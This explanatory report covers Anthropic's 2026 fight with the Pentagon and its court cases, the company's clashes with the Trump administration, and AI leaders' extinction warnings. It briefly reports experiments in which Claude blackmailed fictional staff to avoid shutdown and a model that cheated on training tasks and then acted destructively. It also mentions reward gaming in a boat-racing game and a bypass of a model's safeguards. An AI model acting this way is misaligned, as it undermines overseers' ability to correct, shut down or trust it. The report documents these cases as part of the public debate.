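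Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

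### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and OpenAI said Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

OpenAI said it had almost the same limits as Anthropic but accepted the clause Anthropic had refused, which allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Its contract tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also planned to keep control of its safeguards and involve its staff in deployment. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the promised "safety layer" as "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public was "just straight up lies".

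As a competitor, he had reasons to be harsh, but his underlying objection was sound. If the law permits bulk purchases of personal data, a limit that only requires following the law permits them too. In early March OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The addition suggests that the first version did not clearly cover what OpenAI had told the public it did.

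### Two laws, two rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. The law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Congress passed it out of concern about attacks through the global supply of computer parts. On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

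Lin found that a four-page memo by Michael contained the government's entire rationale. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish criticism. Michael had written in the memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, he had also emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

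In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. It applied a broader law from 2018, under which the risk may come from "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that training Claude to refuse some tasks fell within this definition, whatever Anthropic's intentions. It also gave little weight to the lack of a remote off switch, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one.

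The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because of the timing, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million award. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when he refused the clause.

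Each court had good evidence about the motive. Hegseth had made his threat conditional on the contract term, which supports the majority. But the government also told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly retrain Claude whatever the contract allowed, a risk that signing would not have removed. Most likely the refusal caused the break and the public argument made the punishment harsher. An ordinary decision to change suppliers would not have required a ban on contractors' unrelated business.

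At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it says Claude should not fire weapons. Unpredictability is a good reason for the Pentagon to test any model carefully, but it does not justify singling out the one company that wrote its doubts into a contract.

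Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions a customer dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national-security threat. On October 13, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases.

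For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on defense contracts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all other business with Anthropic.

### Security language with limits

Amodei refused the Pentagon's central demand in a statement that opened by affirming the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". His vocabulary was similar to Hegseth's, even though the two disagreed about the demand.

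His limit on surveillance followed from the national-security argument itself. If the point of an American lead is to protect free societies, AI that lets a government monitor all its citizens defeats the purpose. His January essay had called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including in democracies. The ban on autonomous weapons rests instead on what Claude can do reliably today, so it may not last as models improve. Better models would also strengthen the objection to surveillance.

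Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is the best reply to AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, which argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials should decide how to fight wars, and a supplier that switched off its product during one would be intolerable. But Anthropic stated its limits in advance, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors, so its refusal to sell fell well short of a veto.

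The cost of the refusal is some evidence that Amodei meant it. Hegseth had told him the penalty two days before he refused, and Anthropic later estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government answered that the company's valuation had risen since, though by then Lin had suspended most of the measures. Anthropic may also have expected to gain respect from employees and customers, so the choice was not purely a sacrifice. It still shows that Anthropic could keep its limits despite a demand from a very large customer. Google's 2018 pledge did not face such a demand before the company dropped it.

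Anthropic continued to work for the government after the designation. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, deployed it that month, according to news reports that Lin cited.

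## Anthropic and the Trump administration: what continued warnings cost

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic in October 2025 over a speech about how frightening AI is, and the Pentagon broke with the company in February 2026 over two contract terms. Anthropic is therefore the best available case for studying the consequences a leading developer faced for continuing to warn about AI. Those consequences are hard to isolate, because the company was also fighting the administration over state laws, chip exports and the military's use of Claude.

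### Clark, Sacks and Amodei in October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on October 13, 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

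Clark called himself a technology optimist because he saw nothing that would stop AI from becoming far more capable, and he was hopeful that people could make it work for them. He was also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He gave an example from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI and trained a program to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle mid-course, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing. His other reason was that AI systems had begun to write parts of their successors' code, and he could not rule out that a later system would have its own ideas about how people should design it.

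His requests were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public's worries and publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. "Force us to publish details on this," he said about misaligned systems. He did not name a bill or use the word "extinction". A suspicious reader could still object to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

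By the next day, Sacks had replied on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear ..." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The second accusation makes more sense as a response to California's SB 53 than to Clark's speech. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and Governor Newsom had signed it two weeks earlier. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) likewise described the fight as one over state rules as much as federal ones.

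Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. A couple of days later, Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic for its principles. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported that he said the company had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". He also pointed out that the government had approved Claude for its own use (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

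Amodei answered on October 21. Without naming Sacks or Clark, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed what his company and the administration had in common:

- **Government work:** Anthropic had a two-year, $200 million defense agreement, sold Claude to federal agencies for $1, and supplied classified networks.
- **Energy:** It supported Trump's efforts to expand power supply "in order to win the AI race", and Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania.
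- **Regulation:** It preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.
- **China:** It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, which cost it revenue.

He defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws and its support for SB 53. He also rejected the charge that Claude was unusually biased, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute.

Amodei did not discuss catastrophic risk in the statement, which contains no mention of extinction, biological weapons or loss of control. He used the word "risk" three times and referred to the American lead in AI twice as often. The only risk he described was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". He did admit that developers "are never fully in control" of what their models produce, which was close to Clark's main point, but he was explaining why a chatbot might sound politically slanted.

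Axios judged that Amodei was sticking to positions he had always held. His policies were the same, but his emphasis had changed a great deal since February, when he warned after the Paris summit that people might lose control of AI. He answered a charge of fear-mongering by quoting JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, instead of arguing that the fear was justified. Amodei wrote that Vance's remark "perfectly captures our view".

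### The case against the warnings

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has criticized AI warnings for longer and more often than any other industry leader discussed here. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, and that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*.

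By September 2026 Huang was harsher, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that Altman and Amodei were irresponsible. Because their claims made no sense to him, he concluded that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

The critics have a stronger argument than this guess about motives, and it holds even if no one is lying. A company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that burden start-ups more than itself. Warnings can also work as advertising, since a product that might endanger the world must be very capable. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, placed Anthropic's account of its hacking model Mythos somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution.

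Critics also say that fear itself does damage. In a January 2026 interview, Huang conceded that pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things", but argued that when 90% of the messages are about doom, people stop investing in AI that would be "safer, more functional, more productive" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*). A few months later he added that predictions of an apocalypse could put young people off software engineering when the country needed more engineers (Fortune, 2026). In the critics' view, if American voters become frightened while China's government keeps building, only American companies will slow down. Huang told Axios in July that the United States could hurt itself by fearing the technology too much.

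The argument about start-ups is a weak objection to SB 53 because the law exempts nearly all of them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The argument is a much stronger objection to the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

Investors also kept funding AI. They put $65 billion into Anthropic in a single round in May 2026, although its leaders had warned about AI more persistently than anyone else in the business. Huang's point about engineers is more plausible, but it concerns forecasts of unemployment, and a person can reject those and still worry about losing control of AI. Fear of AI may well have made voters less willing to accept data centers, though bills and pollution were the main issues in the local votes of November 2026.

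Whether warnings help China depends on what the speaker asks for, and Clark had asked only that companies listen and publish information. In July 2026 Huang also complained that some AI leaders were frightening Washington about China's progress, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). His interests help explain both complaints, since fear of AI could slow data center construction and fear of China limits whom Nvidia may sell to.

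Huang does not dismiss safety altogether. He has called it "paramount", and in September 2026 Nvidia released software meant to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority. Hong notes that the software would also increase demand for chips.

The journalist Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but called the company hypocritical. Shapira argued that by building AI in the name of safety, Anthropic "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This charge is harder to answer than Sacks's because it applies even if Anthropic is sincere.

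### What followed from the warnings

Anthropic had several setbacks in Washington between October 2025 and June 2026. Its warnings of catastrophe were not the immediate cause of most of them.

| Cost | Immediate cause | Part played by warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks's attacks, October 2025 | Clark's essay, two weeks after SB 53 became law | Direct |
| Amodei's absence from White House technology events, 2025 | Unknown | Unclear |
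| Loss of Pentagon contracts and a government-wide ban, from February 2026 | Refusal to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude | Small, if any |
| Insults from Trump and senior Pentagon officials, 2026 | Mainly the same refusal | Some |
| Two-week shutdown of Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | Indirect |

Only the first dispute clearly followed from a warning, and it was as much about SB 53 as about the warning. The Pentagon chose Anthropic for its award in July 2025, five months after Amodei's statement on the Paris summit. This suggests that officials tolerated the warnings until the company also helped pass a law they disliked.

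There is only thin evidence that the White House excluded Amodei from events. Axios observed in October 2025 that he had been "noticeably absent" from White House technology gatherings and had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024, but it did not report that anyone had refused to invite him. He had attended the Pennsylvania summit, and his colleagues had attended White House events on health care and education. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that he was still able to meet with administration officials and senators from both parties on December 4.

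The abuse grew much worse in 2026. Trump called Anthropic "leftwing nut jobs", Under Secretary Emil Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", and Pete Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic". Kahn (2026) collected these remarks in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* and found that no other technology company had faced such attacks. Trump and Michael made their remarks during the dispute over terms of use in the Pentagon contract. Similar friction predated Clark's speech. Gizmodo mentioned reports in October 2025 that law enforcement agencies were already unhappy with Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

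Musk repeated in court in the spring of 2026 that AI could kill everyone, yet Kahn's finding implies that officials did not go after him as they went after Amodei. Musk had worked in Trump's White House the year before. Kahn's explanation is that Anthropic, unlike nearly every other large technology company, refused to "flatter or appease" the administration. That is a little too strong, given the praise in Amodei's October statement, but loyalty explains the difference in how officials treated the two men better than their warnings do.

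The June shutdown hurt customers more than any other event. The Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version for wider release, after someone found a way around the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities. According to Masnick, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody until officials agreed, two weeks later, to relax the controls. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos may have made officials quicker to act. But on the day officials agreed to relax the controls, OpenAI said it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a company on much better terms with Trump was treated similarly.

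No penalty against Anthropic can be traced to the dispute over chip exports, but the company lost part of the argument. Nvidia had already won permission to resume selling its H20 chip to China when Amodei visited Washington that December to press for strict controls. Huang was also there, meeting Trump and Republican lawmakers.

Anthropic did not permanently lose access to the president. Trump had a private dinner with Amodei in September 2026, according to CBS News (*Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). That month, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX".

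### Revenue over the same months

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly over the same period as Sacks's attacks, the Pentagon's blacklisting and Trump's ban. In October 2025, Amodei put the company's run rate, which is its current revenue scaled up to a full year, at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. Particle News reports a run rate of about $14 billion for February 2026 and $47 billion by the start of June, when investors valued the company at about $965 billion.

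Federal work was never a large part of Anthropic's business. The defense agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or 1.4% of the October run rate and 0.2% of the June run rate. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government agencies accounted for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

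Anthropic also told investors that its conflicts with governments could drive away commercial customers, partners and staff. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely include such warnings, so this one is weak evidence of actual harm. The greater danger was that the government could take Anthropic's product off the market, as it did for two weeks in June, or forbid federal contractors to buy it. Courts and negotiations limited both measures. Without those limits, Anthropic would have lost far more than its revenue from federal contracts.

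Growth this fast does not show that the conflict had no effect on sales, since nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, just after the shutdown. But customers had already been asking for more computing power than Anthropic could supply, so politics is not the obvious explanation. He also reports that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, enough to survive a long conflict.

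The company's stance also had some benefits. Kahn writes that employees, recruits and some customers liked its refusal to court the White House. The same behavior would have hurt a rival more if it had fewer admirers or depended on government contracts.

### Whether other leaders grew quieter

There is no direct evidence that another company's leader stopped warning because of what happened to Anthropic. The timing also suggests that Anthropic's treatment was not the main cause. Altman had already shifted to talking about competition with authoritarian states by July 2024, and Pichai spoke in Paris about a golden age in February 2025, eight months before Sacks attacked Clark. In September 2026, after the worst of Anthropic's punishment, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's call to slow down.

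David Linthicum, an analyst who studies cloud computing, spoke of a "chilling effect" from the June export controls, but he meant that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order (Fortune, 2026). Rivals also accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused, but they may have wanted the business regardless of what had happened to Anthropic.

If an executive cut a warning from a speech after reading Sacks's post, only drafts or internal messages would show it, and none have surfaced. Executives did have an incentive to hold back. Axios observed that AI companies had "a lot to lose" if they fell out of favor.

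The tone changed most clearly at Anthropic itself. Two days before Amodei's December meetings, its head of national security submitted testimony titled *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025). After the meetings, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company and Trump agreed on the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". Yet *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) leads with the danger to humanity.

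## Extinction warnings that continued in 2025 and early 2026

On stage in Washington, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Five weeks later, in October 2025, he left catastrophic risk out of his reply to David Sacks. Musk, Altman, Pichai and Suleyman also gave warnings between January 2025 and May 2026, mostly in interviews and podcasts, while their companies wrote to governments about power plants, chips and weapons.

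### What the numbers refer to

People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), no scientific method can produce the number, and some people use "doom" to mean human extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. Two leaders who both say 20% may therefore be talking about different events.

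| Date | Speaker and setting | Answer | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Musk, on Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | "Annihilation" |
| March 2025 | Musk, on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | "20% likely, maybe 10%", in 5 to 10 years | Killer robots annihilating humanity |
| June 2025 | Pichai, on Lex Fridman's podcast | "Actually pretty high" | "p(doom)", undefined |
| September 2025 | Amodei, at an Axios conference | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
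| October 2025 | Altman, on Mathias Döpfner's podcast | "Yes" | Superintelligence as the greatest threat to human existence |

Amodei's 25% is the easiest figure to misread. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that the interviewer asked for his p(doom), meaning the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered a vaguer question. He also gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, with no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably dividing the future roughly in two rather than forecasting a particular event. In October 2023 he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That could cover a worldwide dictatorship or an engineered plague as well as extinction. His estimate of extinction alone is presumably lower than 25%, but he did not give one.

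Musk was more literal. His two estimates appear in a collection of dated quotations by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence. He immediately halved the second, which suggests he was unsure of it. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". By February 2026 he thought it "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

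On October 1, 2025, Döpfner, who runs the German publisher Axel Springer, released an interview with Altman on his podcast, *MD MEETS* (2025). Döpfner asked whether Altman still believed, as he had written in 2015, that superhuman AI was the greatest threat to the existence of mankind. Altman answered "Yes" but gave no probability, and the greatest of several threats can still be unlikely. But he also said people should "absolutely" take the risk of extinction seriously, according to *Sam Altman’s latest warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction* (Bilge and Miotti, 2025).

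Altman described three ways for AI to go "super wrong". People might use an obedient AI to build a weapon or break into nuclear systems. An AI might pursue a goal of its own and resist being shut down. Billions of people might follow an AI's advice, each for sensible reasons, until it was in effect making everyone's decisions. He again proposed global governance similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

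Bilge and Miotti, who work for ControlAI, wrote that Altman had consistently played down the risk since mid-2023. His statements about it were certainly uneven. Fortune (2025) noted that he talked about his fears on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, but that neither he nor Von raised the danger to human life. Sixteen days after Döpfner's episode came out, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI persuading people by accident worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). That worry is consistent with his "Yes", but accidental persuasion is the scenario least like extinction.

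Pichai called the underlying risk high and said this made him optimistic, because he argued that all of humanity would unite to prevent the danger if it became serious enough. That would require people to recognize the danger in time and agree on what to do.

Hassabis and Suleyman gave no odds either. In February 2025 Hassabis said that claiming there was nothing to worry about "seems insane", given how little anyone understood such a powerful technology. On a World Economic Forum podcast he called the period after AGI "uncharted territory". Both warnings were about uncertainty and were much weaker than the sentence he signed in 2023. Suleyman was more specific. According to a post by ControlAI (2025), he said in November 2025 that smarter-than-human AI that could improve itself, set its own goals or act with complete autonomy would be "very dangerous" and that nobody should ever build it.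 He added that others in the field "just hope" such a system would not harm people.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained that researchers may use an estimate of 10% to express deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Still, hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. None of these leaders showed how he arrived at his figure, so the figures are better evidence of how worried the leaders were willing to sound than of how dangerous AI is.

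### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that companies could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The number of signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

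The institute released a poll with it, in which 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The institute is an advocate, so the poll's wording may well have favored its position, but the gap between the two figures is large.

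The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* reports that Altman and Suleyman did not sign the call, although both had acknowledged existential dangers, and that Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign either. The Future of Life Institute's list of best-known supporters included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The company executives it named were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, neither of whom runs one of those labs. The institute would probably have named Amodei or Hassabis if either had signed.

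A leader could refuse to sign the later statement without taking back the 2023 warning. A company could agree with the 2023 statement that extinction risk should be a global priority and still continue its work, but the later statement would have stopped that work. Altman had written in June 2025 that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

Suleyman's absence is harder to explain. In April 2024 he had said that people should not invent such a technology "until we can prove unequivocally" that it is safe, which is close to the statement's first condition. He may have thought the ban was too broad. He wanted to rule out AI with particular properties, such as endless self-improvement, whereas the statement covered anything that greatly outperformed people at nearly all mental tasks.

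ControlAI's quotations include no warning from Zuckerberg or Nadella in any year. The group looks for such remarks, so this is fair evidence that the two men rarely, if ever, made them. In 2025 Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was "now in sight", and Meta renamed its language-model division Meta Superintelligence Labs. But Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, said in March 2025 that a crash program to build superintelligence would typically lead to "extreme escalation", with "omnicide" as the worst foreseeable outcome.

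### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Three months later, Amodei gave the most likely reason for his own absence. On January 26, 2026, he published a roughly 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, the longest warning from any lab leader in this period. He argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

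Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that a new country had appeared in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they think ten times as fast as anyone else. The country stands for millions of copies of an AI model running in a data center. He thought such AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He then listed what a national security adviser should worry about:

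1. The AI might have goals of its own and try to dominate the world.
2. Terrorists or disturbed individuals might use an obedient AI to kill on a huge scale.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might put masses of people out of work or concentrate wealth in a few hands, even if nobody misused it.
5. Very fast scientific and social change might have harmful effects that nobody had foreseen.

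The second danger is that AI could give people who want to kill millions the skill to make a biological weapon, which few of them now have. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Still, Amodei thought people should probably worry substantially more about the third danger, in which a government or company seizes power.

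#### His case against "doomerism"

Amodei disagreed about the first danger with both people who think an AI could never turn on its makers and people who think it inevitably will. He cited his own company's experiments against the first group. In one, Claude learned it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge. In another, Anthropic told a model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, concluded it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways.

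Amodei also criticized "doomerism", which he defined as believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way". The usual argument for expecting disaster is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power. Amodei replied that this conceptual argument is not proof. He wrote that real models pick up humanlike characters from the texts they learn from, so they do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He feared instead that a few of a model's many odd behaviors might turn out to be both persistent and destructive. For example, an AI might decide that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game and has to defeat every other player.

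The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a straw man. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the pessimistic argument, who answered that an AI with a hundred goals is as dangerous as an AI with one, because power is useful for all of them. Yudkowsky is right, and his point answers one of Amodei's objections but not the other, that theorists have been bad at predicting what training will produce. Amodei accepted that this uncertainty is not reassuring when he called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability".

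Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" when he could have said "everyone dies". That is a fair criticism of the headings but less fair of the text, where Amodei used forms of "exterminate" three times in one paragraph. He used the word "extinction" only once, when writing about animals.

#### Why the mood changed

Amodei also gave his own account of the shift in public language. He wrote that when concern peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often on social media. In his view, they used language that resembled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He considered a backlash inevitable and said the issue became polarized, then gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, the opportunity in AI was driving political decisions, although "we are considerably closer to real danger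 in 2026 than we were in 2023".

Mowshowitz blamed a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and the tendency to treat a danger as overblown after some time without a disaster. He conceded that the 2023 pause letter had been a mistake and that some proposed rules would have covered models that were too small.

Amodei gave no evidence that alarmists caused the backlash, and his account leaves out his own industry's role. He, Altman and Hassabis all signed the best-known warning of 2023, which compared AI to nuclear war. Companies then lobbied hard against SB 1047. Later in the essay, Amodei offered a rival explanation, writing that there is so much money in AI that even the simplest safety measures are hard to adopt, and that technology companies have become reluctant to criticize the government.

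#### How fear of AI leads to China

Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China was second only to the United States in AI and already ran a high-tech surveillance state. Below it he ranked democratic governments, other autocracies with large data centers, and AI companies. AI that designs better AI could turn a small lead into a runaway one. He doubted that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with such a lead, because its AI might find ways to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches.

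Amodei called intelligent, hard-to-control machines a recipe for "existential danger" and said that keeping the Chinese government from taking the lead was an "existential imperative". He had also raised both concerns earlier, in the Washington conference interview where he gave his 25% estimate, saying that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios, 2025). In February 2023, before the race talk of 2024, Altman had warned that a misaligned superintelligence could cause "grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do the same.

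Amodei admitted that the two fears conflict, since building AI carefully takes time and staying ahead of China leaves little time for it. He proposed export controls, arguing that democracies could delay China for a few years by withholding chips and chip-making tools, and use that time to build AI more carefully. In this argument, export controls serve both caution and the race with China.

The plan depends on someone using the buffer. Amodei did not say how much of it Anthropic would use, and promised only "a slight moderation" in the pace of development. He asked mostly for transparency laws, with stronger laws to follow if the evidence of danger grew stronger. Mowshowitz supported the export controls, but he concluded that Amodei had reaffirmed his commitment to racing and worried that such an adversarial framing would make a good outcome less likely. Amodei was generally skeptical of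 international cooperation on AI, but he made an exception for biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's remedies deserved more attention than his warnings. The remedies included heavier taxes on the winners of the AI boom, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and possibly a constitutional amendment against AI surveillance.

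### Did the audience make the difference?

A skeptic might suspect that leaders kept their warnings for audiences that could neither regulate nor fund them. The same people did speak differently in different settings:

| Speaker | Official setting | Interview or essay |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Senate testimony, May 2025: the good will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" | Podcast, October 2025: superintelligence is still the greatest threat to human existence |
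| Pichai | Paris summit, February 2025: "the biggest risk could be missing out" | Podcast, June 2025: the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" |
| Amodei | Statement answering the White House, October 2025: no mention of catastrophic risk | Conference, September 2025: 25%. Essay, January 2026: AI might exterminate humanity |

The statements in each pair can both be true, because a technology can have enormous expected benefits and still be the greatest danger people face. But someone who heard only the official statements would have had a very different idea of what these men feared. The lobbying documents followed the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention extinction in their March 2025 submissions, and in the same month that Altman said "Yes", OpenAI wrote to the White House about an electron gap with China.

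Lawmakers did hear warnings, however. While working for Trump's White House, Musk gave his estimate directly to Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Amodei gave his in Washington and wrote his essay partly for policymakers, some of whom he accused of denying that AI carried any risk. He showed the essay to Axios before publication, and the resulting *Behind the Curtain* article presented it as a warning to both government and the public.

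The suspicion about investors is harder to test because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in these months and had no public filings to compare. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus warned of existential risk, but securities law gave it a reason to. Amodei wrote in January that many people had advised Anthropic to stop speaking up for regulation and export controls, and that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it ignored them. Investors, at least, did not seem to be put off by the subject.

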